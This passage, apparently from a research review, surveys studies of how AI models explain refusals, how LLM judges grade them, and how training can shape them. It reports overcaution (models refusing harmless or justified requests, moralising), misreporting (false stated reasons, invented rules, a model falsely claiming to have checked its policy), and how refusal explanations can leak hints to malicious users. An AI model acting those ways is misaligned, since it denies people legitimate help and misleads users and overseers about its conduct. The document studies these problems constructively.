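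Li and colleagues didn't test any of these replies on users. They inferred from theories of politeness that condemnation threatens a person's face, so their figures show how often models use wording that might offend, not how often users are offended. The prompts were also meant to be harmful, and many of the people who send such requests have little claim to a gentler answer. Harmless requests that models refuse by mistake would be a better sample for measuring insult.

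App users may also see different refusals from the ones in the study. Li and colleagues reached the models through an API, which doesn't include the instructions a company adds in its own app, such as Anthropic's 2025 instruction not to explain refusals. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared the API and web versions of several major models and found that the web versions consistently moderated content more strictly.

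### Testing models against the rule on preaching

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the rules that developers publish. They had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts for each of 46 statements in OpenAI's rules, collected replies from 16 models, and had three models judge whether each reply followed the statement. One statement was OpenAI's then-current rule that refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy.

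Most models did poorly on this rule, except OpenAI's. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's models did, but did worse on this one because many of their refusals were long and included remarks that a reader could take as judgemental. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that Claude condemns requests more often than GPT models do.

However, the test doesn't distinguish long refusals from preachy ones. A refusal that explained in three friendly sentences why the model couldn't check who owned a phone would have failed. Anthropic had also never promised to follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI now asks for a brief reason and some safe help, so a model that scored perfectly on this test might do badly under the newer rules.

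### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reason a model gives for refusing can be true without being what caused the refusal, and researchers can't tell whether it was the cause by coding the text of the reply. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Zephyr, a small open model, declined to share code for malicious software, saying it was "not capable of writing code", and then outlined the steps that a malicious developer might take. Under the coding scheme, this reply counts only as a refusal that claims inability.

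A model can also give a sound reason for refusing when it has misunderstood the question. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a prompt in Telugu, an Indian language, about whether a named pupil at a Japanese high school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. One model garbled the names of the pupil and the school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then declined, saying it had no access to private information about individuals. Protecting the pupil's privacy was a good reason to decline, but the model hadn't understood who the question was about.

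*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether four models describe their own rules accurately. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, Mittal asked each model when it refused, when it complied and whether phrasing made a difference. In separate conversations, Mittal sent the same models requests from those categories and compared their behaviour with the rules they had stated.

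| Model | Share of replies that matched the stated rule |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% |

In most mismatches, a model claimed that it always refused and then complied. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it refused every request for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten requests in that category. When asked for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, for example, it replied "Of course" and wrote one. The model seems to have invented the rule because Mittal's questions presented proselytising as a category of harm.

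Other mismatches may involve real rules that the models applied badly. The requests included thousands of reworded versions, such as translations or versions in slang, and GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the reworded ones. A model that misses a dangerous request in slang hasn't necessarily misstated its policy. Mittal's results also concern rules that models stated when asked about them in general, and a model might be more accurate about a specific request. Even so, when a model refuses a request and says it never helps with that kind of thing, users have good reason to doubt the claim.

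o4-mini did best, although Mittal couldn't score it on everything. For 13 of the 45 categories, it gave no usable description of its policy. Asked about its policy on hate speech, it answered only, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." The gaps don't explain its lead, because it still beat GPT-4.1 by 80% to 57% on the 32 categories where Mittal could score all four models. When Mittal penalised it for the missing categories, it stayed just ahead, by 57% to 55%.

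In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), models often refused requests while stating considerations that favored helping. The study used a model to generate 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In most cases, the rule was unjust or absurd, or the person had a good reason to break it. A smaller control group involved rules that deserved obedience. Eighteen versions of models from seven families refused 75% of the requests about bad rules. They refused 60% even when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

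In more than half of those refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Suppose a tenant asks how to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families. The model replies that the policy may well be unfair and suggests a lawyer, but refuses to help. Its reply gives the tenant a reason why it might have helped, without explaining why it refused. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models refuse to help people break rules whether or not the rules are any good. Some of the models may have had another reason to refuse, such as the legal risk to the tenant, but human reviewers found that the model grading the replies had detected such reasons too readily.

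A model can also say that it is unable to do something when it is actually following a policy against it. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes long conversations with one unnamed model, which said that a function was "not available" when asked about certain subjects but freely discussed similar questions about other companies. When the user pointed this out, the model agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency from an external point of view". The inconsistency itself is better evidence than the model's admission, because models often agree with what a user suggests.

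Researchers can test a stated reason by changing what it refers to. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) proposes that when a model says it rejected a candidate because something was missing, the tester should supply it and ask again. For the costume request, the tester could keep the monkey costume and make the friend white. If the model then draws the picture, the racist comparison probably caused the first refusal. If it still declines, it may avoid pictures of real people in any costume, and the reason it gave was at best incomplete.

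This test is harder to use in the case of the woman with her father's phone, because the tester would have to give the model proof of ownership that it could verify, and that may not be possible in a text conversation.

Another test is possible with models that write out their reasoning before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model continue from that point ten times, and recorded how often it then refused. This can show which sentence determined whether the model refused. A developer could compare that sentence with the reason in the final reply. A model would fail if it decided to refuse because of a legal risk but told the user the problem was harmful stereotypes. The researchers used prompts that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. When a model refuses every time, there may be no deciding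 sentence to find.

### Using one model to grade another

Reading thousands of replies by hand would be too expensive, so most of these studies use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades other models' replies. Judges are good at recognising refusals but less reliable at assessing a reply's tone and implications, which matter more in deciding whether it is insulting.

Li and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each agreed with the final human labels. Kappa is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

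| What the judge had to decide | Two people | GPT-5.5 and people | Claude Opus 4.8 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model complied | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Which kind of reason it gave | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Whether it condemned the request | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Whether it suggested a morally better course | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

A suggestion like "It would be better to speak to her honestly" reproaches the user without harsh words, and Claude Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 20 such suggestions that people had found. The figures for GPT-5.5 may also slightly overstate how well it performs, because Li and colleagues used the same 100 replies to choose it over another judge. The two human labellers had worked on the coding scheme together, so their near-perfect agreement shows that the definitions were clear, but not that an ordinary user would read the replies the same way.

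Other studies found a similar pattern. In *Blind Refusal*, two human reviewers agreed closely with the judge about whether a model had helped (kappa of 0.89 and 0.93) but much less about whether it had considered the merits of the rule (0.59 and 0.51). *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three models judge translations and summaries of material for criminal courts. The three models agreed almost perfectly about refusals and fairly well about added warnings, but they couldn't consistently score whether content had been toned down without saying so, which is the hardest kind of partial refusal for a user to notice.

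Judges can also apply a rule narrowly. OpenAI's rules told models to add a disclaimer and give only generic advice when someone was in immediate danger. In *SpecEval*, the judges therefore failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although the instructions might have saved a life. A judge with a rule against long refusals might similarly fail a response for including the one sentence an innocent user needed.

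The judges' preferences are a further problem. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B choose between pairs of replies that Chatbot Arena visitors had already voted on. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with visitors, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Technical refusals won 16%, 27% and 24% of the time, respectively.

Part of the gap is because the model judges declared fewer ties. Visitors called a tie in 41% of comparisons involving an ethical refusal, while GPT-4o did so in 19%. If GPT-4o had agreed with the visitors but split the extra decisions evenly between wins and losses, ethical refusals would have won about 19% of the time. They won 31%, so GPT-4o was also more lenient towards them. The same calculation for technical refusals gives about 28%, almost exactly the win rate they got from GPT-4o.

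Pasch suggests that training teaches models to value caution, so they recognise an ethical refusal as the right thing to do. Another possibility is that GPT-4o, unlike the visitor, had no stake in getting the answer. Pasch didn't test either explanation and doesn't claim that the visitors were right. Although a visitor who wants help with a cruel joke is a poor judge of whether a model should write it, they can judge better than GPT-4o whether the refusal felt insulting, and a developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings might miss the insult.

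Moral language can mislead a judge even when the model hasn't refused. In the multilingual study with the Telugu prompts, a model gave step-by-step instructions for an advertising campaign that used an unauthorized deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge found the reply acceptable and cited that section.

### What a better test would check

Most of these measures give each reply a single set of labels, but the same reason can harm one reader and help another. A better test would assess the reply separately for several people who might plausibly send the request. For the locked phone, these could include the bereaved daughter, a jealous husband and someone who found the phone on a train.

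The tester could first measure whether the explanation introduces an association that the reader didn't already have. Before anyone sees the model's reply, the tester could ask people why someone might object to the costume picture. If 90 out of 100 mention the racist comparison, explaining it will tell few people anything new. If only 20 do, the explanation will introduce the comparison to many who hadn't thought of it.

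A tester could check whether an explanation gives useful hints by giving AI agents a harmless puzzle with one crucial step and seeing whether they find that step more often after an explained refusal than after a bare one. The agents should be able to send the request many times with small changes, because explanations that each reveal little may together reveal a lot over twenty replies.

To check for imputed motives, evaluators can list everything the reply states or implies about the person's purpose, character or health, and ask whether the request supports it. This would catch baseless diagnoses as well as accusations. Because automated judges differ from people, the final ratings should come from people who had an innocent purpose when they wrote the request.

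Testing whether a model's stated reason is true requires asking again with the stated obstacle removed, as in the example of the white friend. But a test that only penalises false reasons would favour vague refusals, because "this is against policy" doesn't name anything the tester could remove. That is one reason to also check whether an innocent person can act on the reply, for instance by choosing another costume or going to a different service.

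A reply can pass some of these checks and fail others. "I don't show Black people in monkey costumes, because racists make that comparison" is honest and tells the man exactly what to change, but it introduces the association. The developer has to decide how much each failure matters.

### Weighing the costs

A made-up example shows how that decision might go. Suppose 100 people send the same question about a long procedure, and 98 are harmless while 2 want to hurt someone. The model will decline every request, and the developer has to choose one wording for everybody. Harm is measured in arbitrary units and includes frustration, insult and wasted time for the harmless people, and any injuries the malicious people cause to others. Only the specific reason helps the malicious people, because it names the dangerous step.

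| Wording | Cost per harmless person | Harm per malicious person | Mean cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 3 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Broad category | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Specific reason | 0.5 | 60 | 1.69 |

For the specific reason, the harmless people contribute 98 × 0.5 = 49 and the malicious ones 2 × 60 = 120, for a total of 169, or 1.69 per person. The broad category is therefore the best choice, even though the specific reason is better for 98 people out of 100. If the dangerous step is easy to look up and naming it does only 10 units of harm per malicious person, the average falls to 0.69 and the specific reason becomes the best choice.

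The specific reason is better than the broad category whenever the harm per malicious person is below 24.5. If the harm is 60, the specific reason is better only when fewer than about 1 in 121 of the people asking are malicious. A developer who thinks that harms of 10 and 60 are equally likely should use the average, 35, which is above 24.5, so the broad category is better. The bare refusal is worse than the specific reason even when the harm is 60, so a risk of uplift isn't enough by itself to justify giving no reason.

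The bare refusal can still be better than a badly worded category. If "I can't assist with illegal activity" makes harmless people feel like criminals, and the loss to each of them is 4 units, its mean loss is 3.92, the worst of the three. Smaller measurement errors matter too. If an LLM judge estimates the loss from the broad category at 1 when it is really 2, the true mean loss is 1.96. A developer who trusts the judge will choose the category, even though the specific reason would have a mean loss of 1.69.

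Averaging also implies that enough relief from annoyance could make up for an injury to a stranger. A developer who rejects that trade could first rule out any wording that gives malicious people more than a set amount of help, then choose the remaining wording that is best for harmless people. With a strict limit, the developer in this example would choose the broad category, even if a million harmless people preferred the specific reason.

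## Training models to choose how much to explain

A developer who has decided how much a model should explain must then train it to explain that much, usually in two stages. In the first, supervised stage, the model learns to imitate example replies. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The people who write the examples and the scoring rules therefore determine how much the model explains, sometimes without meaning to.

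### How OpenAI trains safe completion

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse. OpenAI had taught an earlier model, o3, to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. o3 supplied the figures needed to set off a firework charge from a distance when a user asked in neutral technical language, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5's training method, safe completion, is meant to avoid this by judging the reply instead of the request.

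In the supervised stage, OpenAI pairs a request with its written policy for that category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. A reasoning model consults the policy, writes out its reasoning and replies. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe replies. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains a new model to produce the same reasoning and reply. This model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the risky details, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives.

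In the reinforcement stage, two reward models each score the final reply from 0 to 1. One scores how well it follows the safety policy, and the other scores how helpful it is. Training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A refusal can count as helpful if it is open and well reasoned, or if it offers good alternatives. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
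|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a safe reason and alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The same refusal, with a reason that also names the dangerous step | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula strongly favours explaining over a bare refusal, which suits OpenAI's current rules.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many ways besides safety training. A *dual-use* prompt is one that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

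| Kind of prompt | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness of safe replies, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Over 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 percentage points higher |

The unsafe replies also became less dangerous. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers also compared the matched models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

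The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects how OpenAI defined the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3. A model that replaces bare refusals with safety advice or alternatives will gain a point or two, whether or not the user wanted them.

### What the scores miss

The safety score covers the whole reply, so it should fall if the reason given for a refusal helps someone cause harm. OpenAI's policy forbids replies that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", including by troubleshooting or suggesting ideas. But the reward model has to detect that one sentence in a polite refusal lowers that barrier. Even if it does, the harmful reason may still earn a higher reward than a safe one. In the invented example, the reason that names the dangerous step earns more until its safety score falls below about 0.86.

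GPT-5's reply to the question about the firework charge shows how hard it is to judge how much to explain. The reply listed the details GPT-5 wouldn't provide, which was harmless because the user had already named them. It then listed the specifications to request from manufacturers. A professional would find that useful, but a novice with bad intentions would also learn what to look for.

Yuan and colleagues measured policy violations and the severity of harm, so revealing harmful detail while explaining a refusal could have counted against a model. But their results don't show whether the harmful detail in an unsafe reply came from the explanation, the alternatives or the partial answer.

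The researchers didn't measure whether replies insulted users. An accusatory reason might lower the helpfulness reward, which is supposed to reflect the user's well-being, but it could score higher than a bare refusal on the scale they used for testing. Suppose the model tells the woman with her late father's phone that breaking into phones is a crime and can lead to prison. This might score 2 as safety education, while "Sorry, I can't help with that" would score 1. She would probably prefer the bare refusal. The human reviewers might have marked down such a reply, but they were rating the helpfulness and risk of harm of replies to other people's requests.

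One of the published training examples is rather preachy. A user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, mentions "the obvious ethical issues", warns of serious consequences and advises the user to save up. The reproach has some basis because the user has described a theft, but a model that learns from such examples may also lecture people who haven't.

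Offensive associations are even less likely to affect the scores. A policy against hateful content would penalise a racist joke about the man's friend, but probably not a refusal that explains the comparison between Black people and monkeys in order to condemn it. The reward model could even score that explanation as more helpful than the offer of a lion costume, because it is more open about the reason for refusing.

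OpenAI had already developed a way to score some of these things separately. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each refusal, such as whether it was judgmental, insulted the user or cited a policy. They added the answers to the ordinary reward, giving each a weight:

total reward = ordinary reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

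Here p₁ is the probability that the first statement about the reply is true, and w₁ is how much that statement matters. The researchers set the weights using sets of replies that they had ranked by rule. For example, a perfect refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above a dangerous answer. The largest grading model agreed with the researchers' labels 91% of the time on judgmental language and 99% of the time on insults.

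The training improved the style of refusals, raising the share of a medium-sized model's refusals that met OpenAI's ideal from 0% to 77%. Training on human ratings reached 94%, but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. OpenAI's ideal at the time was an apology and a statement of inability with nothing added, so these figures measure brevity as well as politeness. One refusal that the researchers classed as judgmental declined to explain how to make a bomb and offered help with something that "doesn't threaten people's safety and lives". That offer implies something about the user, but even a neutral reason would have broken the rule against additional content.

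A developer could keep the questions about insults and drop the one that penalises explanations. It could also add questions, such as whether the reason mentions a demeaning comparison that the user didn't, or identifies a dangerous step that the user hadn't singled out. The second question would be harder to grade, because the grader would need to know which step is dangerous.

### Training on the reason alone

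Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tried to reduce over-refusal by separating the refusal from the reason for it. A typical safety example begins with a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explains the danger. They divided 256 such replies into the *refusal statement* and the *rationale*, and trained models on either part or both. Each model also learned from 1,024 ordinary instruction-following examples.

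They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look alarming, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. XSTest and OKTest are sets of harmless questions.

| What the training replies contained | Complied with harmful requests (two test sets) | Answered XSTest | Answered OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% | 44% |
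| Statement, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3% and 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 4% and 5% | 80% | 72% |

The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second model replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous.

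Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening phrase encourages the model to react to individual words. In one test, they used the refusal statement only in training replies to requests that contained "steal". The model then answered 52% of harmless questions about stealing, down from 64%. Starting every training reply with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with safety, also made the model refuse more harmless questions.

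The main benefit is fewer mistaken refusals. Kim and Kim counted whether the models complied, but nobody rated whether the reasons were insulting or revealed too much. The specific reasons worked best because they taught the model what was wrong with a request, but that doesn't mean users should always read them. A trainee shop assistant can likewise learn detailed reasons for turning customers away without repeating them to every customer.

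Fewer mistaken refusals would still spare some people an insult, such as the user who asks how to break into the car detailing business. But when the model does decline, training on reasons alone may make matters worse. The reply about blowing up a house contains only the reason, which is the part that might insult the user, and the user has to infer that the model is declining.

A compromise would be to put the refusal statement at the end. In a separate comparison, moving it from the beginning to the end of the training replies raised the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Users would still read the reason before learning that the model was declining. Developers could also train the model to work out a specific reason privately and then give a short refusal, but Kim and Kim didn't test whether this would keep the benefit.

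Training on reasons alone made the models somewhat less safe than training on both parts. On one of the sets of harmful requests, Llama complied 6% of the time after training on reasons alone, compared with 2% after training on both parts. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 6% and 0%. On tests that disguise harmful requests to trick the model, the two methods did about equally well.

### Adjusting refusals after training

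A company that uses someone else's model may want it to explain refusals differently without retraining it. *Refusal Tokens*, by Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), presents an early method for adjusting refusals. They trained Llama-3 8B to begin each reply with a special marker showing whether it would answer or refuse. One version had five refusal markers, for requests that were unsafe, incomplete, impossible to settle or beyond the model's abilities, and for those that treated the model as human.

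The model assigns a probability to each marker before it writes the reply. An operator can set a threshold, say 0.7, and allow a refusal only when the probability is higher, so raising the threshold produces fewer refusals. Blocking one marker entirely reduced refusals of that kind and had little effect on most others. Refusals of requests that treated the model as human were harder to control, partly because those requests overlapped with other categories.

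These markers control whether the model refuses, and Jain and colleagues didn't use them to choose explanations. But an operator could attach a different explanation to each one. A request beyond the model's abilities could get "I can't open links", while a dangerous request would get only a broad reason. The operator could hide the marker from the user but save it so a reviewer could see what kind of refusal the model had made. A developer could also define the markers by level of detail, with one for a bare refusal, one for a broad reason and one for a specific reason. The model would still need training examples showing when to use each one.

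Another method changes the model's internal calculations as it writes. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Researchers can average the activations for requests the model should decline and subtract the average for harmless ones to get a *direction* associated with refusing. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more often.

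Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three small models. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The explanation depended on which direction was added. One produced reminders that the model isn't human, another produced brief expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements, professional disclaimers or warnings about illegality.

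This suggests that a developer might be able to make refusals less moralising without changing how many there are. The published method is too crude for that, because at the strengths the researchers reported, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused at least 93% of the harmless test prompts, whichever direction they used. The method could also make explanations false. If a model is declining because a request is dangerous, pushing it towards "I don't understand" will produce a reason unrelated to the danger.

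Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) present a more targeted method in *ALTSTEER*. They had a model refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, either in one short sentence or with a reason and a safe alternative. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for explaining, after removing the part that overlapped with refusing. When the model receives a harmful request, the method pushes it towards refusing at first and then increasingly towards explaining. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the push to refuse has fallen to half its starting strength, while the push to explain has grown by half.

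In tests on two small models, this produced more refusals with constructive alternatives while preserving performance on harmless tasks. Kwon and colleagues also measured a *leakage rate*, which is how often replies that offered an alternative also gave away something unsafe. A developer would want to know something similar about replies that give reasons. But their direction combines reasons with alternatives, so developers can't use it to adjust one without the other.

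Kwon and colleagues treated more explanation as an improvement, as did *SafeSwitch* (2025), which trained an extra component to make refusals more informative. A mechanism for controlling how much detail a refusal gives would also have to reduce that detail when a reason could do harm, and there would have to be some way to identify those cases.

### Models that reason about written rules

A written policy could help a model decide how much to explain. The supervised stage of safe completion uses *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI's name for training a model to reason about written policies before it replies. *STAR-1* (2025) applied this to eight categories of risk. Its policy for each category states the objective and how the model should respond, so a developer could add instructions about what to explain. For example, a privacy policy could require the model to mention that either a yes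 or a no would reveal something about a phone number, while a weapons policy could forbid it to say which part of a request raised concern.

Training can make a model describe its rules much more accurately. Mittal found that without this training, models often described their own rules incorrectly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model so that its explanations and behaviour would match. Training the explanations to match the behaviour raised their accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Training the behaviour to match the explanations raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations from 1% to 10%.

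More accurate explanations help malicious users as well as honest ones. If a stated rule predicts nearly every refusal, a malicious user can work out which requests the model will accept without testing them. The untrained model's explanations were vague, so they helped both less.

A model that has learned a policy may also repeat parts of it. In its reasoning about the firework charge question, GPT-5 quoted a policy phrase about "highly actionable instructions", then told the user that it couldn't help with "detailed, actionable instructions". This phrase reveals nothing dangerous, but repeating a policy that listed the warning signs of a weapons project could do harm. OpenAI's reward gives the model more incentive to repeat its policy, since it counts a well-reasoned refusal as helpful.

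A model can also reason about a detailed policy without explaining it to the user. When o3 refused the more suspicious request about the firework charge, its reasoning also quoted the policy, but its reply was only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." These are single examples, and OpenAI's results don't show how often models repeat something they should have left out.

The model's account of its reasoning may also be false. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), researchers trained models to look up a safety policy when needed. They had to correct training examples in which the model falsely claimed to have consulted it. Their instructions for these corrections include an example in which the model, asked about locks, says it searched for "lock advice" and found no relevant rules. A user who read "I checked our policy"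 in a refusal would reasonably believe it.

Even genuine reasoning may come too late to affect the decision. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and examined their reasoning. The models rarely explored how a harmful answer might go. When they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful. Kim and Kumar concluded that the reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already chosen.

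They solved this by scoring the reasoning and the reply separately, rewarding the reasoning for considering harmful possibilities, up to a limit, and the reply for being safe. Applying the sum of the two scores to everything the model wrote didn't work well, because the sum didn't show which part had earned which reward. When each part received its own score, a small model learned to explore a dangerous request privately and then decline it.

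The same approach might work for explanations. One score could reward the model for identifying the real reason for a refusal in its private reasoning, and another could reward it for telling the user only as much of that reason as was safe and useful. A grader would also have to compare the reasoning with the reply, because a model could earn both rewards by reasoning accurately and then giving the user a pleasant excuse. Kim and Kumar didn't try this, and one of their examples ends with a refusal and no explanation.

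### Examples in which only the explanation should change

All of these methods need examples of the right amount of explanation, but in ordinary training data that amount varies along with other things, such as the topic. If dangerous requests always get short refusals and harmless-looking ones always get long ones, the model may learn to match length to topic without considering who is reading. A better training set would contain pairs of conversations in which the model should decline the same request but explain itself differently. The pairs below are invented.

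| Request the model declines | What the user adds | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of his friend in a monkey costume | "It's for his birthday." | A few words about avoiding a hurtful image, and the offer of a lion |
| The same picture | "If you won't draw it, please tell me exactly why." | The racist comparison, stated briefly |
| Help finishing a long procedure | "I'd like to finish it this weekend." | A broad reason |
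| The same procedure | "I've started, and my eyes are stinging." | A warning to stop and get to fresh air, including what the danger is |

Other pairs could keep the reader the same and change the stakes. The dangerous step would be in standard school textbooks in one version and hard to find in the other. The set would also need pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the party is in May or June, where the explanation should stay the same. Otherwise the model might learn to change its explanation whenever any detail of the request changed.

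Pairs like these would prevent a reward model from simply preferring long or short explanations. Suppose it scores a long reply and a short reply for two readers, and the long one is right only for the first reader. Mu and colleagues trained their reward with a penalty for each comparison:

penalty = max(0, 1 + score of worse reply − score of better reply)

If the reward model ignores the reader, the long reply's score minus the short reply's score is the same number, d, for both readers. The penalties for the two readers add up to max(0, 1 − d) + max(0, 1 + d), which is at least 2. The total can reach zero only if the reward model scores the replies differently for different readers.

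Users can lie about their circumstances, so labellers shouldn't assume that a user is telling the truth. Someone could claim that their eyes are stinging to find out what a procedure produces. Labellers would have to choose the explanation that is best across everyone who might plausibly write that message, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. In this case, they might accept giving a liar some information because withholding it could leave an honest person breathing poisonous gas.

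Researchers have built several data sets with some of these features:

- *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses pairs that ask for the same kind of thing, such as someone's phone number, but call for different grounds for refusing: lack of knowledge in one case and safety in the other. The reason changes because the request does.
- Kwon and colleagues' pairs, like Kim and Kim's general and specific reasons, vary the explanation for the same request. They don't include a reader who would make one explanation better than the other.
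- *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) repeats the same tasks while telling the model to adopt different personas. It measures whether the model refuses.
- *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes different settings to the model, such as a children's homework programme or a sex-education teacher preparing materials for adults. The researchers wanted these settings to change the model's decision.

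None of these sets keeps the refusal fixed while varying the reader so that the right explanation changes, and no published training set seems to. *Introspective Coupling* is somewhat encouraging because its settings very rarely turned an answer into a refusal. That was a problem for the study, but it suggests that describing the reader may often leave the model's decision unchanged.

The set might not need to be large. Kim and Kim changed their models' behaviour considerably with 256 safety examples, and Mu and colleagues needed only 518 hand-labelled replies to tune their graders. Choosing how much to explain is probably harder to learn than a style of refusal, so a few hundred pairs would be reasonable only as a pilot. The developer could keep some pairs out of training and use them for the five checks described earlier.

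Labelling would be expensive for dangerous subjects, because only an expert can judge how much a sentence would help someone build a weapon. Publishing the labelled pairs would also be risky, because each would contain an explanation marked as too revealing, which is what a malicious reader would look for. Researchers could release the pairs about insults and offensive associations, use harmless puzzles in place of dangerous procedures, and keep the rest private.
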